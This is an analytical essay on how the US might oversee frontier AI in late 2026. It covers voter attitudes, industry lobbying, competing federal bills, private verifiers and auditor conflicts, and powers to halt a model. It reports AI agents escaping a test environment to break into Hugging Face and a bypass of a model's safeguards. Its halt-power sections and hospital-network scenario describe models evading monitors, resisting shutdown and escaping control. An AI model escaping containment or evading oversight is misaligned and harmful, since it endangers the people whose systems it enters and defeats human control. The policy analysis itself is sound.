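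Local complaints probably account for much of the 56%. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked for reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% said they generally distrusted AI or its industry.

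Annenberg's two surveys also suggest that people's views on data centres are fairly separate from their views on AI regulation. Between early spring and early summer, opposition to a local data centre rose from 49% to 61%. The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Nor was the issue at the top of voters' minds. CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same about the cost of living. Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to restrict data centres, but their message on AI law is much vaguer. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to address AI but did not make clear how. Bills before Congress would audit developers, make them liable for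 hacking by their AI agents, or pause advanced development altogether, and a voter who answered "crucial" might support all of them or none.

### What companies ask for and what they lobby for

OpenAI has asked for regulation but has often resisted particular laws. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, and in September 2026 the company called for mandatory national safety rules. But TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. In 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that Congress should handle the matter. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect developers from state AI bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

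These positions are more consistent than they look, because OpenAI has long preferred federal rules to state ones. But its move from supporting voluntary rules to supporting mandatory ones is a change. It came after the Hugging Face attack, when binding rules already applied in California and the EU. OpenAI may have decided that more were coming anyway. A national law would also especially benefit the company if it displaced stricter state laws. The latest plans for the FRONTIER Act would keep those laws, so OpenAI's reaction to that version should show whether it wants federal rules or mainly wants relief from state ones.

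Anthropic has supported specific laws more often, but it bargained hard over SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they weakened the bill, Anthropic said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and published its own framework for regulation in June 2026. Anthropic would find it easier to compete if the law required its rivals to do what it already does, though that does not make such rules bad.

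Meta is more openly opposed. When it refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Nvidia sells chips to the developers, so anything that slows training could reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and that a federal law would be wiser. Nvidia's best-documented lobbying is about exports. Lau and colleagues report that Huang lobbied for months before the administration decided that December to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

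The voluntary accord that Meta and Nvidia signed in September 2026 required much less of them than a statute would. But Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

Employees have sometimes publicly disagreed with their employers. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former staff of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. The signatories were self-selected, so the letter isn't evidence of what most employees thought. But they had inside knowledge, and they thought their companies could feasibly test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards, which the bill's opponents had questioned.

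#### Money in elections

Political donations are a stronger sign of what the industry wants than public statements, because they cost more. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

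Some technology companies' spending in the 2026 elections was not about AI. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that a committee funded by cryptocurrency companies spent $55 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate race. Although Brown campaigned against data centres, this spending should not count as opposition to AI laws.

His victory suggests that money has limited influence when voters can see what they object to. But few voters will follow an argument over a compute threshold or the definition of a reportable incident. Stigler's theory of regulation would predict that companies have the most influence over details like these, and SB 53's sponsors did make concessions to opponents on the bill's revenue threshold and audits.

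## Who would oversee frontier AI

Members of Congress disagree about which office should supervise AI developers, though few voters have a view on it. Members have proposed the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency, and several new agencies. Some would leave much of the checking to private firms, and others want the states to keep a large role.

### The federal bills and where they stand

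The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. The draft also covered research, cybersecurity and jobs. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the sponsors divided the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills containing most of the package passed the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The sponsors put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

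Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. The July bill would displace them only on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but its sponsors' summary mentions no expiry date. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the deadline for reporting an incident also fell from 15 days to 72 hours.

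Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for developers that let AI do most of the design work on its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. She released a summary on 19 November but not the full text.

| Proposal | Main overseer | Status in early December 2026 |
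|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | New Commerce Department official, with licensed private verifiers | In two House committees; Trahan is revising it |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Introduced 10 November; in two House committees |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New federal agency | Introduced in both houses in September |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Federal government, with outside reviewers | Outline published 19 November |
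| National AI Charter Act | New charter authority | Framework published 1 October |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Introduced in July |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Introduced in 2025 |

Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors will then have to start again in a friendlier Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats by Lau and colleagues' count. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need 4 Republican senators to pass, but 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives to survive a veto. President Trump opposes binding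 rules, and any federal overseer that Congress creates in 2027 would answer to him until January 2029.

### The Commerce Department

The Commerce Department already has a small AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind voluntarily. The FRONTIER Act would add an under secretary for AI security with power to write rules, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has a separate plan under which the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would lead model testing, according to Crowell & Moring. Part of his plan is also called the SAFE AI Act.

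Having an existing department oversee frontier AI saves time, but the Commerce Department also promotes American business. Under the U.S. House's July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary, so the Senate would not get to question or reject the candidate.

A recent dispute over chip exports shows why an AI overseer in the Commerce Department would have trouble convincing the public that it had cleared a model on the merits. Lau and colleagues recount a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and sending a case to prosecutors may just mean that it is serious. But House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with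 the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions.

### The security agencies

Because some of the most important tests need classified knowledge, the American AI Security Act, a bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the NSA review models before release and again after substantial changes. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

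If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. American drug law worked that way until 1962, when Congress changed it after thalidomide. The rule protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed NSA would approve models by default. The review is also tied to release, so it would probably have missed the unreleased model that OpenAI's agents used to break into Hugging Face.

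The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which has spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic over the terms for using Claude. Because the department buys AI models and negotiates over their safeguards, it has an interest in the result of any review. The NSA also does most of its work in secret, so the public could not easily tell whether its reviews were fair or careful.

The Energy Department might avoid some of these problems because its national laboratories have supercomputers and scientists with security clearances, and it does not depend on AI companies for weapons. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would create a testing programme in the department and require developers above a compute threshold to take part.

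The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security shutdown powers. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, helps hospitals, water companies and local governments defend their networks, so it would often hear about an AI attack from the victims. It also has money, since Senate appropriators recommended about $2.68 billion for it in November. But companies tell CISA about their weaknesses partly because it mostly cannot punish them, and they may share less if it starts policing them.

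*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies combine their expertise to agree on a scale of hazard levels, each with required safeguards, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. The scale would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. This would address a real gap, because without a standard an overseer can only offer opinions. The plan allows six months, which looks optimistic because there is no agreed test for whether a model will escape human control.

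### A new agency

A new agency would neither promote an industry nor buy AI systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI's risks. The pause would put heavy pressure on Congress to create the agency, but some of that pressure would come from companies that would accept a weak agency to get one quickly.

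The same bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents have already shown that they can get into such systems, so the scope of the ban depends greatly on how many of the criteria a model must meet.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees. Broadband Breakfast reports that the authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, while larger ones would need approval from Congress. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and executives would certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. Having Congress vote on each large developer would give the decisions a strong democratic basis but would also open them to lobbying.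 American states used to charter corporations one at a time and largely gave up the practice in the nineteenth century, partly because it encouraged bribery and favouritism.

Supporters of a new agency usually want it to be independent, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could fire the leaders of any agency with ordinary regulatory powers. A new agency could still be more specialised than the Commerce Department, but it would hardly be more independent and would take longer to start. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, even though many of its staff came from existing regulators.

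### Existing regulators, the states and an international body

The Trump administration, in its March 2026 framework, opposes creating a federal body to write rules for AI in general and prefers existing agencies and industry-led standards (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Relying on existing agencies is the cheapest option, and a bank regulator understands lending software better than a new AI agency would. But no existing agency is responsible for what happens inside an AI company while it trains a model. Britain has also left AI mostly to its existing regulators, but in September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

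States have passed frontier AI laws, while Congress has only debated them. Tam, in *United States*, notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and that Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that follow industry practice became law. States are independent of the president, and most of their attorneys general answer directly to voters. However, few state officials can see classified information, and no state can negotiate with China.

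An international body could reach developers in several countries, which would help with the race between developers that a national law leaves unsolved. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites in countries that have agreed to inspections. That year Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* an organisation that would certify governments instead of companies, checking whether each country enforced agreed standards on its own developers. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and restrict chip exports to them.

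In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the United States can stop airlines from adding American routes if their home country supervises them badly. A similar system for AI would need both the United States and China to join, and each would worry that inspectors might pass secrets to the other. It would also need a competent regulator in every member country, so it could not replace national regulators.

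### A market in regulation

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a way to use private expertise without leaving AI companies to supervise themselves. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that show they can meet it. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete for clients by finding cheaper or better methods, and the government would cancel the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target.

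Under this sensible design, elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists paid market salaries work out how to test for it. A private regulator can change its methods in a week, whereas a federal agency may need a year or more to change a rule. Hadfield and Clark recognise that the regulators could compete by being lenient, so the government has to check their results.

Officials can judge a regulator by its results when accidents are frequent. With self-driving cars, for example, they could compare crash rates after a few months. This method works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a careless regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing one each year, and a careful regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the careless regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the careful one a 99.5% chance. Officials looking only at disasters could hardly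 tell them apart, so they would have to examine near misses and the quality of the tests.

California has considered two versions of private oversight. SB 813, by state Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. An early version would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. This resembles Scherer's certification scheme, but with private bodies doing the certifying, a developer could look for the most lenient one and get the same legal protection. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. Neither bill appears to have become law.

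Fathom, an organisation that backed SB 813, sees the FRONTIER Act as the first federal plan of this kind. Fathom argues that testing methods written into a statute would soon be out of date, while competing verifiers would keep improving theirs.

#### Two kinds of check in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act requires an annual audit of large developers and a more demanding assessment of very large ones. In the audit, an outside firm checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a poor framework could pass by following it faithfully. The assessment is meant to prevent this by requiring a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It covers models that the developer uses only internally. The verifier reports at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold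 the report back.

The bill defines "good enough" as safeguards that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a strange judgment to leave to a private firm. A verifier can estimate how often a model evades its monitors, but it has no special authority to decide whether faster drug research is worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly pandemic. In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government makes that decision. Congress could fix this by setting a maximum level of risk itself or by telling the under secretary to set one.

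Verifiers would also have a strong reason to be careful. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a proper remedy, and the developer ignored it. But a verifier could protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

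### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to please the client. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and approved accounts that hid the company's condition. The problem could be worse with frontier AI because there are so few clients. If three verifiers each had two of six developers as clients, a verifier could lose half its income from this work by offending one of them.

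The best evidence on how to reduce auditors' conflicts of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

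The FRONTIER Act would adopt only some of these protections. It would bar auditors and developers from having financial interests in each other, and bar developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the result. Verifiers would have to disclose where their money comes from. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers are still independent. But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, and could replace it.

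Congress could go further by having the under secretary assign verifiers at random and pay them from a fee on all very large developers. The government would also need to repeat some of the tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Checking results this way is harder for AI than for smoke, because two competent teams may use different tests and disagree in good faith. Random assignment would also require developers to show their most valuable secrets to a firm they did not pick. The bill reduces that risk by allowing reasonable security and confidentiality restrictions on verifiers.

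Outsiders will also miss things that employees know. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The July text lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, but the under secretary doesn't have to read any reports except the developers'. An employee who knew that managers had misled a verifier would have no obvious place to report it.

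#### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits twice a year sees what the company has prepared. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch a test environment being built, follow internal discussions and ask questions before decisions become final. Such an evaluator might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was insecure before its agents escaped.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers train their models and whether they will hold back a model when something looks wrong. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he wants a law to require independent evaluators with "employee-like access". He would also make testing compulsory and have government agencies or licensed private firms do it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic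 προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that Anthropic already works with evaluators who have inside access. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* also proposes placing people inside the companies, but as federal examiners with access to all facilities and models.

A federal examiner who finds something alarming can report it to a superior with legal powers. A private evaluator invited by the company may need the company's permission to publish, and the company can end the arrangement. Both could grow too sympathetic to the people they work beside, as bank examiners sometimes have, so they should rotate between companies. A law could give private evaluators much of the examiner's protection by guaranteeing their access and requiring them to report serious dangers to the government.

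### Staff and money

Different agencies currently hold the technical skills and the legal powers needed to oversee frontier AI. Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the most capable government tester. It reported having about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but it needs developers' consent to test their models. The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers, but many of its staff work on policy or promoting AI instead of enforcement. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, compared with the 140 the Commission had planned.

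The American centre has little money or legal power. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, Congress allowed up to $10 million for it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would have made it a permanent office with $300 million over three years. That is ten times the 2024 limit each year. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no comparable sum, although some of the money may have moved to one of the other bills. The fee developers would pay under the FRONTIER Act would cover only the cost of a public register of their names and owners.

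An AI overseer would need far fewer staff than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has roughly 2,800 and a budget of nearly $1 billion, because it would supervise only a handful of developers. But those staff would be expensive. Most federal civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000 a year, and a frontier developer will pay a good researcher several times that. Congress has let financial regulators set higher salaries and could do the same for an AI overseer.

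Money should not be a serious obstacle to oversight. If five very large developers shared the cost of a $200 million overseer, each would pay $40 million a year. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as very large only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so the fee would be at most about 1.2% of its average yearly AI spending.

Time may be a bigger problem. If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act in January 2027, the rules for licensing verifiers would be due in July 2027. If the under secretary licensed the first verifier that month, very large developers would have until July 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until January 2029. Several generations of models could appear before then.

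| Overseer | Expertise and access to secrets | Independence and accountability | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Some testing experience; limited access to secrets | Answers to the president and promotes business | Fairly quick to start, but needs much more money |
| NSA | Strong on cyberattacks and classified threats | Belongs to a department that buys AI; hard for the public to check | 30 to 60 days per review |
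| New agency | Has to recruit almost everyone | One mission, but the president can fire its leaders | Slowest federal option to start |
| Existing sector regulators | Know their own industries, not model training | Established procedures and courts | Cheap, with large gaps |
| States | Few specialists; little classified access | Independent of the president; mostly elected attorneys general | Quick to legislate, with some duplicated cost |
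| Licensed private verifiers | Can pay market salaries; few have clearances | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them | Adapt quickly; cost taxpayers little |
| International body | Could draw on many countries, which would guard their secrets | Depends on its most powerful members | Slowest of all |

No overseer in the table does well on every criterion, which is a reason to divide the work. Security agencies could run the classified tests, and private verifiers could run most of the others. A civilian official could assign the verifiers and take responsibility for the result. But somebody must see all the results and make the final decision, which nobody at the FAA did for the 737 MAX's software.

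### A federal minimum or a single rulebook

Congress must also decide whether its rules should set a minimum that states can exceed or replace state laws, including stricter ones.

Technology companies mostly want a single rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group estimates that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's assumption that state laws are slowing adoption. The estimate also has little bearing on frontier laws, which cover only a few very large companies.

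Opponents of displacing state AI laws value them as a fallback if federal law falls short. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that displacing them would be a "generational mistake". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it was worse than nothing as written because it would displace state laws. A single national rulebook is riskier the less often Congress acts, because a mistake could stay in force everywhere for years.

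The debate has moved towards a federal minimum standard that states can exceed. Trahan's November summary adopts this approach, as does the outline from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Jacobs calls the outline "a floor – not a ceiling" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, says it leaves room for her state's own safeguards. Anthropic's position also appears to have changed. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. InfoCom reports that by the end of the month Amodei wanted a federal minimum that let states go further.

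Under a floor, somebody still has to decide which law is stricter, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. Sometimes the answer is easy. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is stricter than California's law on incident reports because it sets a shorter deadline and counts any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. That text would very probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But a state might demand a report within 24 hours for a shorter list of incidents, and then neither law would be clearly stricter. An AI law could handle this the way health privacy law does, which also leaves stricter state rules in place. Its regulations define "more stringent", and the rules are compared one provision at a time.

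The order in which the provisions take effect also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress could displace state laws quickly, while the tests and certified assessors meant to replace them take years to develop. Under the July text, large developers would have a year to publish federal safety frameworks. If California's law stopped applying on the day the president signed the bill, they could spend that year with no binding duty in the United States to have a framework. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

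## Who may halt a model, on what proof and with what appeal

The federal government has already halted two frontier models, using powers that Congress created to control exports. In June 2026, the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the ban extended to Anthropic's foreign employees and that the company switched both models off for its customers.

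A trusted partner of the government said it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic called the method simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. Before the department lifted the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

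The government's concern may have been justified, but outsiders can't tell, because export law did not require the department to publish its evidence. That law also exempts most export decisions from ordinary judicial review, so Anthropic had little choice but to negotiate. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit a new model to customers the government had approved. Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Several proposals would replace these improvised halts with a defined power.

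### What officials could stop, and when

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed power to halt a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' July text would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model helping someone build or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

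The Secretary would have to start with a provisional order, which could last up to 45 days. He would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close to allow it. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. He would have to consult the under secretary for AI security but would not need that official's agreement, so he could halt a model that the government's own specialists considered safe.

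An order could be narrow, for example forbidding only tests that connect the model to the internet. Unless it said otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not avoid it by quickly retraining the model. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay, but anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

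The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires only the risk to be imminent, not the catastrophe. A model that might well cause a disaster next year arguably presents a risk today, so a Secretary could use that reading to halt models on fairly speculative grounds. Congress should specify how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

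This emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make another halt like the one in June harder but not impossible, because officials could cite a different reason, such as keeping American technology from foreign rivals.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, order a model halted, but only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". The incident could be unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or did $100 million of damage. It could also be conduct that has done no harm so far, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown or hiding its actions from its monitors. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Lieu's office,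 instead describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

That trigger is easier to prove than a forecast because investigators can read the logs, but it comes too late for a model that tests show to be dangerous and that has not yet done anything. Homeland Security could order the company to limit access to the system or shut it down, and the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records. When it writes rules on shutdown capability, the department must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup system.

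The American AI Security Act is closer to a licence than to an emergency power to halt a model. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA would have full access to a model and could extend its 30-day review only once. The developer could not release the model during the review, even without any evidence against it. The NSA would look for dangerous capabilities but would not have to show that anyone was likely to misuse them.

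In Europe, the Commission can ask for risk-reduction measures when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Withdrawing a model is more drastic, but the AI Act requires only that it be necessary and appropriate. The power applies to models on the market, so a provider could withdraw a model from sale and keep using it internally.

Anthropic's draft bill is the only one of the five designs that would require a judge's approval before a model is halted. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model's release or use, and no other agency could suspend the model. The department would need to show a foreseeable and near-term risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or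 the model escaping its developer's control, so help with a chemical or nuclear weapon would apparently not count.

Baker Botts adds that none of the incidents that leading laboratories have disclosed caused damage on that scale. This would not necessarily prevent an order, because the test concerns foreseeable risk, not past harm. Anthropic lost the use of two models in June and fought the Pentagon in court for much of the year. It therefore has an obvious interest in putting a judge between itself and federal officials, though its argument for doing so may still be right.

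Some members of Congress want Congress itself to impose a halt. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Officials would then have to prove only that a model could improve itself.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

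None of these designs states how probable the harm must be. Officials can make two mistakes. If they halt a safe model, they waste C, the cost of a needless halt. If they leave a dangerous one running, the public suffers H, the harm that a halt would have prevented. Let p be the probability that the model will cause that harm. The expected cost of halting is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × H. Officials should halt the model when doing nothing costs more:

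p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

This is Judge Posner's test for an injunction, with the chance of harm in place of the plaintiff's chance of winning.

Suppose a needless halt costs $0.5 billion. If the feared harm is $1 billion, the lowest figure that counts under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, officials should halt the model when the probability of that harm exceeds 33%. The threshold falls to just under 5% for a harm of $10 billion and to 0.5% for $100 billion.

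In an ordinary civil case, a claim must be shown to be more likely true than not. That standard would be far too strict if a judge applied it to the catastrophe itself, because a 50% threshold makes sense only when a needless halt would do as much harm as the disaster. But a judge could sensibly apply it to the facts behind the forecast. Officials would have to show that the model probably did escape, or probably can write working attack code, and then explain why this creates a large enough risk to justify a halt.

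The formula assumes that a halt prevents all the harm. If somebody has already copied the weights, a halt may prevent very little. If it would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises to 83% for a $1 billion disaster and to about 5% for a $100 billion one.

It also treats C as fixed, though a long halt causes greater losses than a short one. It may leave out the losses to those who depend on the model, such as a hospital that uses it to read scans, and the advantage a halt gives a less careful rival. Developers may also investigate or report less if an honest report could get their model halted. Counting these effects would raise C.

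The most serious difficulty is that nobody can measure p. At a threshold of 0.5%, well-informed people could easily disagree about whether a model qualifies, and an official could justify halting almost any frontier model by imagining a big enough disaster. The formula is a good reason not to demand near-certainty, but a statute that enacted it would hardly limit the government. Requiring evidence of specific conduct or test results gives a court something it can check.

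### An escaped model in a hospital network

A hypothetical incident shows how the five designs would work. A developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model, which its engineers also use to write code. On day 0 the model's agents escape and enter the network of a hospital group with sites in Boston and Dublin. They read patients' drug doses but change nothing. On day 2 the hospitals' staff block the intruder without knowing what it is. On day 7 the developer discovers that its own agents were responsible. It repairs the test environment and wants to resume the next morning.

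| Design | When the developer must tell officials | What officials could order | What they would have to show | Developer's first appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | By day 10 | A halt to the tests, to internal use or both | A present or impending risk of a catastrophe | A hearing in the Commerce Department |
| American AI Security Act | When it submits the model for review before release | Changes before release; nothing during testing | Dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities | Probably a federal court |
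| AI Kill Switch Act | By day 22, if the incident counts | Limits on access, or a shutdown | That a covered incident occurred | Homeland Security within 48 hours, or the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| EU AI Act | By day 12 under the code of practice, if the Act applies | Measures to reduce the risk; there is no product to withdraw | Serious and substantiated concern | The EU's General Court, within about two months |
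| Anthropic's draft | The outside evaluator has 72 hours after identifying an imminent risk | Nothing without a judge, who could block the model's use | A near-term risk of a catastrophe | Probably the D.C. Circuit |

The hospitals could call CISA on day 2, but nobody would yet know that an AI model was involved. Any deadline for the developer to report the escape would start only on day 7.

The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on the day he heard. He would need to explain how a model that had only read some records could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which would not be difficult if it could have altered the doses. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the FRONTIER Act for letting the government see a great deal but act only on large events. That is slightly too harsh, because the Secretary needs to show only the risk of a large event. Still,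 if the agents had entered a bakery chain's systems instead, he would receive a report about an escaped model but probably could not stop the next test.

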